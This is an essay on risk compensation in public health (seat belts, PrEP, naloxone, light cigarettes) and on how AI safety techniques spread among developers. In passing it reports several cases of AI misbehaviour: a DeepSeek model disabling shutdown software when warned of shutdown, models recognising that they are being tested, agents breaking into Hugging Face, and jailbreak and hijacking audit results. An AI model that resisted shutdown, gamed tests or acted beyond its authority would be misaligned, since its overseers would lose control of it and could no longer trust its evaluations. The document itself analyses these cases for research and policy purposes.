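The more a measure cuts the risk of each use, the more use has to grow to cancel the benefit. If there are no other harms, the break-even formula implies that 11% more use cancels a 10% cut in risk, but it takes ten times as much use to cancel a 90% cut.

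In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim that riskier behavior can cancel out the entire benefit of a safety measure. He studied US rules from the 1960s that required seat belts and other safety devices in cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, but Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. He argued that safer cars led people to drive more dangerously, and that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them.

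Most later researchers who reanalysed the same kind of data disagreed with Peltzman about the size of the effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but thought the engineering gains far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found that drivers compensated little or not at all.

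Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) used data on individual drivers, because national totals can't show whether the drivers who got safer cars were the ones who drove worse. Their result was closer to Peltzman's. They found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. Antilock brakes give drivers an obvious way to do this, and Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites studies in which drivers with such brakes followed the car in front more closely. Drivers have less reason to change how they drive when they don't notice a safety feature, such as a padded dashboard.

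Racing drivers are paid to go fast, so they have an unusually strong reason to take more risks when their cars become safer. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safer Formula One cars left the number of driver casualties unchanged between 1963 and 1973. But the added risk doesn't always cancel the whole safety gain. According to the study that Econlib cites, a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries in NASCAR, the American stock car series, although accidents per race increased.

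Use can also grow for reasons unrelated to safety. The US road death rate fell 77%, from 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to 1.26 in 2023. But Americans drove about three and a half times as far, so annual deaths fell only by a fifth, from roughly 51,000 to 41,000. These totals understate what safer cars and roads achieved, because at the 1966 rate about 179,000 people would have died in 2023. Growth in the use of a safer product counts against the safety work only if the work caused it, which is why the inevitability premise matters so much in the dispute over AI.

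### Pills that prevent HIV

Since 2012, people at risk of HIV have been able to take a preventive medicine called PrEP. Opponents feared that men who took it would stop using condoms. The British PROUD trial tested this well because it randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men to get PrEP either immediately or a year later, and each man knew which group he was in. In a placebo trial, men have less reason to stop using condoms because they don't know whether they are taking the real medicine.

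Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the deferred group, an 86% lower rate. At that level of protection, risky sex would have had to increase about sevenfold to cancel the gain. Some men reported more sex without condoms, but other sexually transmitted infections were about as common in both groups.

Larger studies of ordinary use found somewhat more compensation. In the Australian state of Victoria, Michael Traeger and colleagues found that the recorded rate of infections such as chlamydia and gonorrhoea rose by 41% after people started PrEP. People on PrEP were also tested more often, which picks up infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. After adjusting for this, the researchers found a rise of 12%. PrEP doesn't protect against these infections, so they are among the harms that a repair doesn't reduce, which are r in the break-even formula. Extra use adds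 to those harms even while the main danger falls.

### The naloxone dispute

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if given in time. By mid-2017 every American state had made it easier to get, for instance by letting pharmacists supply it without an individual prescription. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee argued that these laws might fail to save lives, because people might use more or stronger opioids knowing naloxone could save them, and people who survived an overdose might keep using.

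Doleac and Mukherjee used a method called difference-in-differences. If opioid deaths rise by 2 per 100,000 in a state that passes a law and by 5 per 100,000 in a state that doesn't, the estimate is that the law prevented 3 deaths per 100,000. This works only if deaths would have changed by the same amount in both states without the law. To make that more plausible, they adjusted for each state's earlier trend and for other drug laws.

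An early version of *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* found that in cities, the laws led to 15% more opioid-related emergency visits and 30% more opioid-related theft, with no change in deaths on average but a 14% increase in the Midwest. The published version (2022) kept the main conclusion but also said that naloxone has a clear and important role in harm reduction.

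Other teams found the opposite result on deaths. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, studied the same kind of law over a longer period. McClellan, Lambdin and colleagues (2018) also examined a national measure of non-medical opioid use. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019), in *Association Between State Laws Facilitating Pharmacy Distribution of Naloxone and Risk*, analyzed laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone on their own authority separately from weaker laws. The weaker laws did little to reduce deaths, according to RAND's *Allowing Pharmacists to Directly Dispense Opioid Antidote Can Sharply Cut Opioid Overdose* (2019).

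| Study | Data | Opioid deaths after the law | Signs of more drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees and colleagues | 1999–2014, by state and year | 9–10% lower, mostly in states that acted before 2011 | No rise in recreational use of painkillers |
| McClellan and colleagues | To 2014, by state | 14% lower | No rise in non-medical opioid use |
| Abouk and colleagues | 2005–2016, by state | 27% lower in the second year and 34% lower later, under the strongest laws | 15% more non-fatal emergency visits |
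| Doleac and Mukherjee | 2010–2015, by city or county and month | No change on average | 15% more emergency visits, 30% more opioid-related theft |

Doleac and Mukherjee found the same rise in emergency visits as their opponents. People may have overdosed more often. If overdoses rose by 15% and deaths stayed level, each overdose became about 13% less deadly and riskier use cancelled the whole gain. But the rise could also include people who would otherwise have died at home, or whose friends were now more willing to call an ambulance. AHA's *Study* (2019) reports that Abouk and colleagues called the cause unclear. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledged that emergency visits could overstate or understate the change in overdoses, since some people who revive a friend with naloxone never call for help.

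Naloxone can also raise the count of emergency visits by keeping people alive who later overdose again. Doleac and Mukherjee could not separate this effect from people choosing to take more risks. In *The moral hazard of quantitative social science* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman objected to their calling it an unintended consequence, since saving drug users' lives was the purpose of the laws. He was also suspicious of any argument in which an indirect effect outweighs the direct one, and he thought some of the curves in their graphs fitted noise.

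The hardest problem in studying these laws is that states passed them because people were dying. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found that overdose deaths rose after naloxone laws, including deaths involving cocaine. Naloxone doesn't reverse a cocaine overdose, and it is hard to see why it would make people take more cocaine. A more likely explanation is that states passed the laws while the whole drug supply was becoming more dangerous, partly because dealers were mixing in fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid. Doleac and Mukherjee tried to rule out such trends. They found no similar effect on suicides, heart disease or traffic deaths, and their results held when they dropped one state at a time. But none of those checks would detect a change in the drug supply.

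Alexeev (2026) reports in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* that some of the dates for the naloxone laws were wrong, and that nobody can verify where the Google search figures that Doleac and Mukherjee used as a sign of interest in naloxone came from. He also told Filter, in *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*, that the police records showed almost no opioid-related theft in 2015. When he corrected the faults and used a stricter comparison, the rise in emergency admissions disappeared. That removes much of the evidence that naloxone made people reckless, though it doesn't show how many lives the laws saved.

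The results may conflict because, until February 2016, people who got naloxone from a pharmacy generally had to fill a syringe and inject it correctly. Peet, Powell and Pacula (2024), in *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone*, found that the early laws added only 1.4 pharmacy claims per 100,000 residents before the nasal spray Narcan arrived, and 9.2 afterwards. Deaths from opioids other than synthetic ones such as fentanyl fell significantly in those states only once people could buy the spray. If this explanation is right, studies that ended in 2015 mostly measured laws that put little naloxone in anyone's hands, so they were unlikely to find a large fall in deaths or much risk compensation. But the 2024 findings are hard to reconcile with the 2019 study, also co-written by Powell and Pacula, which reported large falls in deaths using data that ended in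 2016.

*Systematic Review of the Emerging Literature on the Effectiveness of Naloxone Access* (Smart, Pardo and Davis, 2020) judged the evidence inconclusive on whether naloxone access reduces deaths. Of the 31 naloxone studies reviewed in *Illicit drug supply, naloxone availability, and overdose mortality in the fentanyl era* (Khezri, Holm and colleagues, 2026), 13 reported fewer deaths and nine reported no effect.

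Studies that observe drug users directly are more useful for the narrower question of whether naloxone makes people take more risks. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* reports that studies of heroin users found no clear evidence that it does. One likely reason is that naloxone causes sudden withdrawal in dependent users, which they badly want to avoid. An AI assistant that catches its own mistakes has no similar side effect to discourage people from relying on it.

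### Light cigarettes

Cigarettes offer critics of reliability work their best precedent. After researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, manufacturers promoted filters and later "light" brands with less tar. Many smokers who were worried about their health switched to them.

The tar figures came from a machine that took one small puff a minute, under the method the US government adopted in 1967. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters, which let in air and diluted the smoke that the machine collected. Smokers wanted a certain amount of nicotine, so they took bigger and more frequent puffs than the machine did, and many covered the holes with their fingers or lips. A cigarette that produced half as much tar as another on the machine could deliver about as much to a smoker.

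In 2004, Jeffrey Harris and colleagues used data on almost a million Americans to compare lung cancer deaths by type of cigarette. Smokers of medium-tar, low-tar and very-low-tar filtered cigarettes had about the same risk of dying from lung cancer. Only smokers of high-tar unfiltered brands had a higher risk. The first filters may therefore have helped a little, but smokers compensated almost fully for further reductions in tar.

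Light cigarettes also offered an alternative to quitting. Hilary Tindle and colleagues found in a national survey from 2000 that 37% of current and former smokers had used light cigarettes to reduce the risk to their health. These people were about half as likely to have quit as other smokers. Some of them may have chosen light brands because they had already failed to quit, so the difference doesn't prove that the brands kept them smoking. But in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the manufacturers had known light cigarettes were no safer and had marketed them to keep smokers who might otherwise have quit. Congress later banned the word "light" from packets.

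The sellers profited from continued smoking and designed the cigarettes around a test that did not resemble real smoking. The cigarettes' only real safety gain was dilution, which smokers undid, and they could recover the missing nicotine without noticing. Carmakers profited from driving too, but a seat belt holds a driver in a crash whatever the manufacturer claims about it, and the government counts road deaths independently.

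Even honest AI developers can make the cigarette makers' mistake. A model may do well on a safety test because its training resembled the test, or because it recognises that it is being tested, as Apollo Research suspected of GPT-6 Astra. A model can also perform well alone but fail to help the people who use it. In a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 members of the public, language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 95% of written cases. People who consulted the same models identified them in fewer than 35%, no better than people using their usual sources. The models' users often left out necessary details or missed the right suggestion among several.

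### Which conditions hold for AI

Harm reduction works best when people have already decided to do the risky thing, as a needle exchange's clients have. The several hundred million people who use ChatGPT every week are in a similar position, and making their assistant more honest is unlikely to change whether they use AI. But a better safety record might persuade a hospital that is still considering whether to let an AI agent prescribe drugs. The same research could therefore reduce harm for existing users and encourage adoption among those who are undecided.

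It also matters who gets hurt. Most of the risk of injecting falls on the person who injects, so he has a reason not to offset the protection of a clean needle by taking more risks. In Peltzman's account, safer cars led drivers to take more risks, which harmed pedestrians. AI resembles driving more than injecting in this respect. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim wasn't their user and had not agreed to the test. A manager who lets an agent answer customers unchecked saves his own time, but some of the agent's mistakes harm the customers. People whose risks fall on others have less reason to stop before the extra risks they take cancel out the safety gain.

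Another difference is that an AI company earns more when people use its products more. A volunteer at a needle exchange gains nothing if her clients inject more often, and a university researcher who publishes a way to make chatbots admit uncertainty is in much the same position. The company's safety work can still be worthwhile, as carmakers showed, but the company has a reason to choose a flattering test. Outsiders should therefore measure the result, preferably by counting failures in real use.

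Public health also deals mostly with harms that happen one at a time. If a needle exchange in one city fails, researchers can compare it with another city, and officials can close it. They can also learn from statistics on thousands of overdoses. A loss of control over a powerful AI might leave nobody able to make such comparisons. As in the hepatitis C arithmetic, halving the number of failures may barely change the outcome if a system will meet many opportunities for disaster and one failure is enough. Reliability work on that danger therefore has to be nearly complete to do much good, whereas halving the number of invented references does half as much good as eliminating them.

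Finally, AI systems become more powerful every year, while a clean needle protects against the same viruses as it did in 1984. The opioid supply is an exception, and it shows that a stronger product can make a safeguard less effective. Of the 18 studies of drug supply that Khezri and colleagues reviewed, all but two linked more fentanyl in police seizures with more overdose deaths. Although the antidote naloxone became much easier to get, annual opioid deaths in the United States rose from about 42,000 in 2016 to about 80,000 in 2023, before falling sharply in 2024. Peet and colleagues note that regulators approved a nasal spray of another antidote, nalmefene, because naloxone was relatively ineffective against fentanyl.

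Naloxone probably still saved many lives in those years, since dealers had their own reasons to switch to fentanyl, which is cheap and easy to smuggle. But anyone who judged naloxone by how well it worked against heroin would have expected too much of it against fentanyl. Safety methods that work on this year's AI agents may also become less effective on later ones, and that may happen faster than it did with naloxone.

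### Chatbots people already confide in

The conditions for harm reduction are best met among people who already talk to a chatbot about their health or despair. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. A chatbot that refused to discuss the subject would not make them safer. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians and retrained the model. It reported that on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI designed and graded that test itself, and the test didn't measure how many lives the changes saved.

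OpenAI had made a similar change two months earlier for questions that might be dangerous to answer. Its older models tended either to help fully or to refuse. It trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could, so somebody who asks about mixing two drugs might get a warning about the interaction instead of a refusal. The company's researchers reported that the method made answers more useful and the remaining failures less serious. Since the same technique did both, a critic of reliability work could object to the added usefulness while a supporter welcomed the reduced harm.

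Answering is better than refusing only if the answer is right. In 2025, Kaixuan Wang and colleagues tested whether AI models answer correctly using HRIPBench, a set of 2,160 questions that people who use drugs might ask, such as how much of a substance is dangerous or whether two substances are safe together. Leading models at the time made mistakes, some of which could have seriously harmed a user who relied on them.

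California regulates companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners, instead of banning them. Since January 2026, the state has required companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, after several families had sued it over harm to their children, including suicides. To judge which approach works better, researchers would need to know how many of those teenagers gave up companion chatbots and how many moved to a less careful service.

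## Where published reliability techniques end up

A teenager who loses access to one chatbot may move to another. The new one's safety depends partly on which safety methods its developer has copied from other companies. The fourth premise of the argument for reliability work is that the methods that spread this way do more good than harm. RLHF, the technique Christiano defended, has a long enough history to be the first case to examine.

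### How RLHF spread

In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system from human comparisons. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip. OpenAI published code for applying the method to its language model GPT-2 in 2019. In March 2022 it described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned with RLHF. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. On tasks based on a given text, the tuned models made up facts about half as often as GPT-3.

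Other developers could soon use RLHF too. Anthropic published its own RLHF paper in April 2022, along with a set of human comparisons, and by April 2023 several free software packages could run the training. Meta released Llama 2 with its weights in July 2023, sixteen months after the InstructGPT paper. It had tuned the chat versions on more than a million comparisons of its own and on public ones, including some from Anthropic. Stanford researchers had meanwhile found a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on the comparisons without a second model to predict ratings. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024.

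RLHF trains a model towards whatever the developer asks people to reward. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before it tuned the model to be harmless. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, quote a tester who found that the early version did its best to satisfy any request, however harmful. Meta trained one rating model for helpfulness and another for safety. A developer in a hurry can copy the helpfulness training and skip the safety training. When the French company Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it noted that the chat version had no moderation mechanisms.

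### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method for making models less harmful with far fewer human ratings. The developer writes a list of principles, the constitution. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against the principles and rewrites it, often several times. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace the human ratings used in RLHF.

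Anthropic used constitutional AI for Claude, and Hugging Face published an open recipe for it in February 2024. That December DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, described using the method in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3's votes on answers served as rewards in its own training. The company credited the method with much better results in "subjective evaluations" and said that adding more principles could steer the model further. It did not mention refusing harmful requests in its account of the method.

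DeepSeek used Anthropic's technique for reducing harm to produce answers that people like. The technique rewards whatever behaviour its principles specify. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) applies the idea to faults in a model's reasoning, which mainly concern capability. A Swiss public research initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles drawn from the country's constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) breaks the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude into separately scored criteria whose weights a developer can adjust. Another company could set the weights to keep the behaviour its customers like and reduce the rest.

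*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* reports that constitutional AI, used for its original purpose, makes models considerably less harmful but also less helpful, and that training small models on the examples it generates can damage them. A developer that uses the same method for a different purpose may avoid most of these drawbacks.

### Code, data, people and copied answers

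Publishing data along with a paper saves other developers work. In April 2024 researchers at OpenAI described the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to prioritize its developer's instructions over its user's, and its user's over any text it finds in a document or on a web page. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for this training. The method still needs much improvement. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which open-source models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that commercial models also sometimes let a user's request override the developer's rules.

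Staff who change jobs take know-how with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, also used to work at OpenAI. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that he warned in November 2026 that models would soon be able to do real harm in hacking and biology. Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. Staff who change jobs can therefore spread concern about safety as well as technique, though Tencent had other reasons for caution.

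A developer can also copy a method's results without using the method, by training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". This is called distillation. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $500 to generate 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, then used them to train one of Meta's models to follow instructions. They got much of the benefit of OpenAI's training without doing any RLHF. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation because it sells Claude.

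Distillation may not preserve a model's refusals. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a student model that the American firm CTGT trained on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the student's was that the evidence showed there were camps. CTGT had built the student for financial work, so its training examples may have contained few political questions. CTGT also sells distilled models, which gives it a commercial interest in the result. The test covered only political censorship, but a student could lose a teacher's refusals to help with weapons in the same way.

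A careful developer's safeguards may limit what its imitators learn. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was much weaker at writing software attacks than the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. If Moonshot trained it on the outputs of a model that blocks such requests, there would have been few good attacks to copy, though this explanation is a guess.

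### What customers pay for

All this suggests that developers may copy the methods that please customers and neglect those that cost money or make the product less useful. Customers want an assistant that doesn't invent facts and an agent that ignores hidden instructions, because a hijacked agent could send their passwords to a thief. But refusing to write a software attack mainly protects strangers, and it drives away security firms with honest reasons to ask. Customers also never see the months of testing before a release.

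If the hypothesis is right, less careful developers should do fairly well at preventing invented facts and hijacking, and badly on refusals and internal testing. Alternatively, they might eventually copy everything but take longer to copy the costly parts, in which case all the gaps should close over time.

The first large audit was discouraging on both counts. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. With a common trick for getting round refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American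 models. Under the hypothesis, DeepSeek should have cared about hijacking, but it had neglected the problem, perhaps because few customers were yet running agents on its models.

A later CAISI audit fits the hypothesis better. In July 2026 the agency published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

| Test | Whom good behaviour mainly protects | Result for GLM-5.2 |
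|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, using the best of 31 public attacks | The customer | Never hijacked |
| 30 openly malicious requests about hacking | Other people | Refused most of them |
| 10 long tasks of building a working software attack | Other people | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Other people | Answered more often than American models did |

GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American models. Z.ai loses almost no business by refusing openly criminal requests, since few paying customers make them, but it would lose legitimate business by refusing to build an attack when nobody has mentioned a crime. Z.ai published no results of its own for hijacking or refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether it used the instruction hierarchy or some other method.

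In the refusal tests, CAISI ran the American models with their outside filters on, as the public gets them, but ran GLM-5.2 without any, as someone who downloaded it could. Part of the difference in refusals therefore comes from comparing a hosted service with a downloaded model, and the version that Z.ai hosts might have refused more. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) similarly found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks. The model completed a simulated break-in to a company network in one of ten tries.

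One of CAISI's official tasks is to assess Chinese models, and the politicians it answers to have a stake in the results. When it published its DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has also published findings that help his case less, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, can't test the hypothesis because it covered only ability, censorship and popularity. It did show that customers don't automatically choose the Chinese product. In the model's first month, people downloaded it less than a twentieth as often as they had downloaded OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

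The Chinese group Fangcun AI has also audited DeepSeek. It ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash in October 2026 and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several of them. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that it was about to be shut down, but in only 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Customers pay for a model that obeys explicit orders, and DeepSeek seems to have trained that well, but the model was much less dependably cautious when nobody asked it to be. Fangcun took no money or computing time from DeepSeek, but warned that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested.

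### Invented facts and internal testing

Measurements of how often models invent facts give the hypothesis some of its best support. Vectara, which sells tools for finding and checking information, has models summarise short documents and uses another model to look for claims that the document doesn't support. In January 2025 it found such claims in 1.3% of summaries by a small open-weight GLM model, 1.5% of GPT-4o's and 3.9% of DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek also sold R1, which reasons at length before answering and was better than V3 at mathematics, but 14.3% of its summaries contained unsupported claims.

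Artificial Analysis, a company that sells comparisons of AI models, tests them on 6,000 factual questions. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In February 2026 it reported that GLM-5, from a Chinese open-weight developer, had the lowest rate of any model it had tested. GLM-5 improved largely by declining to answer more often, which is honesty in the sense used here. The developer led only briefly, and newer models have since replaced all the models in that comparison.

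The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked seven experts to grade nine developers on evidence gathered up to June.

| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F | F |
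| xAI | F | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba came close to OpenAI and did better than Meta on current harms, a grade that depends partly on how models behave in standard tests. Z.ai and Alibaba both failed on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. The hypothesis predicts this pattern. But the grade for current harms also covers privacy, accidents and military work, and a company that tests in private and publishes nothing would also fail on risk assessment. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and companies can earn credit in the index by answering its survey and endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence.

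### How long a lead lasts

A careful developer's safeguards stop protecting the public from a dangerous ability once a less careful developer offers the same ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. A few weeks earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had cited estimates of four to eight months for open-weight models. CAISI put the gap between the two countries at about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 with the general ability of a model from the previous December and the hacking ability of one from February.

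The size of the gap depends on the test. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 42% and 78%. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, so estimates based on public tests probably understate the lag.

Restricting access to a model may keep its hacking skills from most people for only a short time. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for vetted organisations in June 2026. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that it scored within three points of Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark. Anthropic's restrictions had therefore kept that level of skill from most people for about five months. That delay is useful if defenders spend it repairing their software. It is also about as much time as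 a developer can give up before its rivals catch up. If Anthropic pauses for six weeks and nobody else does, a lead of seven months falls to five and a half.

One advantage of the lag is that it gives open-weight developers time to build published safety methods into their models, if they want to. A method published alongside the strongest current model is available to them months before they have a model of the same strength.

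### Safeguards in published weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Researchers have therefore looked for protection that is harder to remove, mainly by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. In August 2025 a team from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained models on text after filtering out material useful for biological weapons. The models withstood extensive retraining on such material, far more than safeguards added at the end of training could, and showed no loss of unrelated ability. They could still use dangerous information if the prompt contained it.

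The method worked less well for hacking. Moonshot filtered hacking material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's hacking ability by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on the company's own test, where its predecessor had scored 33. If both figures refer to the same test, filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot concluded that better programming data had made the model better at hacking. Filtering worked better for biology because few other tasks require knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned most of what hacking requires.

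The surest protection is to keep the weights private, as Alibaba did with its newest Qwen model in November. But researchers and small companies then lose the main benefit of open-weight models. Xiaojian Li, Fangcun's founder, told Ding and Anderson that filtering was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but could not remove all the risk.

### Who slows down

Amodei counts on published safety methods spreading to other companies and lowering the risk from everyone's models. Some people in the safety field expect the opposite when regulation is weak. They argue that cautious laboratories will adopt each new safeguard and slow down, while reckless ones will ignore it and take the lead, attract more investment, and use their stronger models to speed up their own research. These critics would rather spend the money for safety research on efforts to pass laws that bind everyone.

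So far the most careful companies have also been the most advanced. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the three best grades in the index and the strongest models. This doesn't prove that caution does little to slow a company down, because rich companies can afford both research and safety staff. But reckless developers would need a long time to catch up. If a careful developer leads by seven months and extra testing delays each new model by a month, the lead lasts for seven models.

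The critics' argument also applies only to methods that slow a developer down. DeepSeek's use of Constitutional AI improved its product. Less careful developers readily adopt such methods, as Amodei hopes, and their customers get fewer invented facts. But the same methods help those developers sell models that will write software attacks for strangers. When a method slows developers down or loses them customers, the critics' prediction of uneven adoption fits the audits better than Amodei's hope.

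Both safety policies and retreats from them have spread among AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, which looks like the race to the top, although legal deadlines in Europe and the United States gave them another reason to publish. One company's retreat makes it easier for the next to follow, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

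Governments can change which published techniques are worth copying. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking vital infrastructure. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot then released models with reduced hacking ability. The proposal can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November and would have had to filter its data before training the model, so it had probably begun before the proposal. But the ministry and other parts of the government had already been signalling concern, and the case suggests that safeguards like this, which make a product less useful, can spread when a developer expects trouble without them.

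### Choosing what to publish

Guest and colleagues think alignment work is very valuable overall but can backfire. They want governments and charities to favour work that reduces risk much more than it adds usefulness, because companies already pay for research that makes models more useful. Examples include detecting when a system starts to behave in an unfamiliar way, and building deliberately flawed models to study the flaws. They also worry about systems that are safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing them but too dangerous for everyone else. To address this, they suggest licences that let a regulator block a release, restrictions on access to very large computing clusters, and better protection of weights against theft. They also propose limits on publishing the weights of the most powerful models, to stop malicious people from removing the safeguards.

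Another option is selective publication. If a finding could both reduce risk and help developers build more powerful systems, its discoverers might share it only with people who are putting safeguards on such systems. Safety researchers study the inner workings of models to detect deception, for example, but one team wrote that it could not have designed a model able to handle longer texts without ideas from that research.

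In an example with invented numbers, a careful developer has 60 users and does 1 unit of harm to each, while a careless developer has 40 users and does 2 units to each, for a total of 140. A new technique halves the careful developer's harm. If the inventors share it only with that developer, the total falls to 110. If they publish it, the careless developer copies only the parts that customers like, which reduces its harm per user to 1.5 units, and the total falls to 90. Publication is better unless the improved product increases the careless developer's users by more than a third, if the added users are new to both developers, or by more than half, if they all come from the careful developer.

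The example covers only accidents in ordinary use. If the technique also helped the careless developer build a model that could take over computer networks, that new ability would matter much more than a few extra users, and the case for keeping the technique private would be stronger.

But secrecy is hard to keep. An employee who changes jobs remembers what she learned, and a rival can copy a model's answers without knowing how its developer trained it. A withheld method may reach other developers only a few months later than a published one. Secrecy also shuts out people who would have used the work well. The Swiss researchers behind Apertus could use constitutional AI because Anthropic had published it. Guest and colleagues add that outsiders can't check or improve a method they haven't seen, and conclude that selective sharing will often be the wrong choice. Such checks proved useful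 after OpenAI published its instruction hierarchy, which describes how its models should rank instructions. Outside researchers showed how often commercial models failed to rank them that way.
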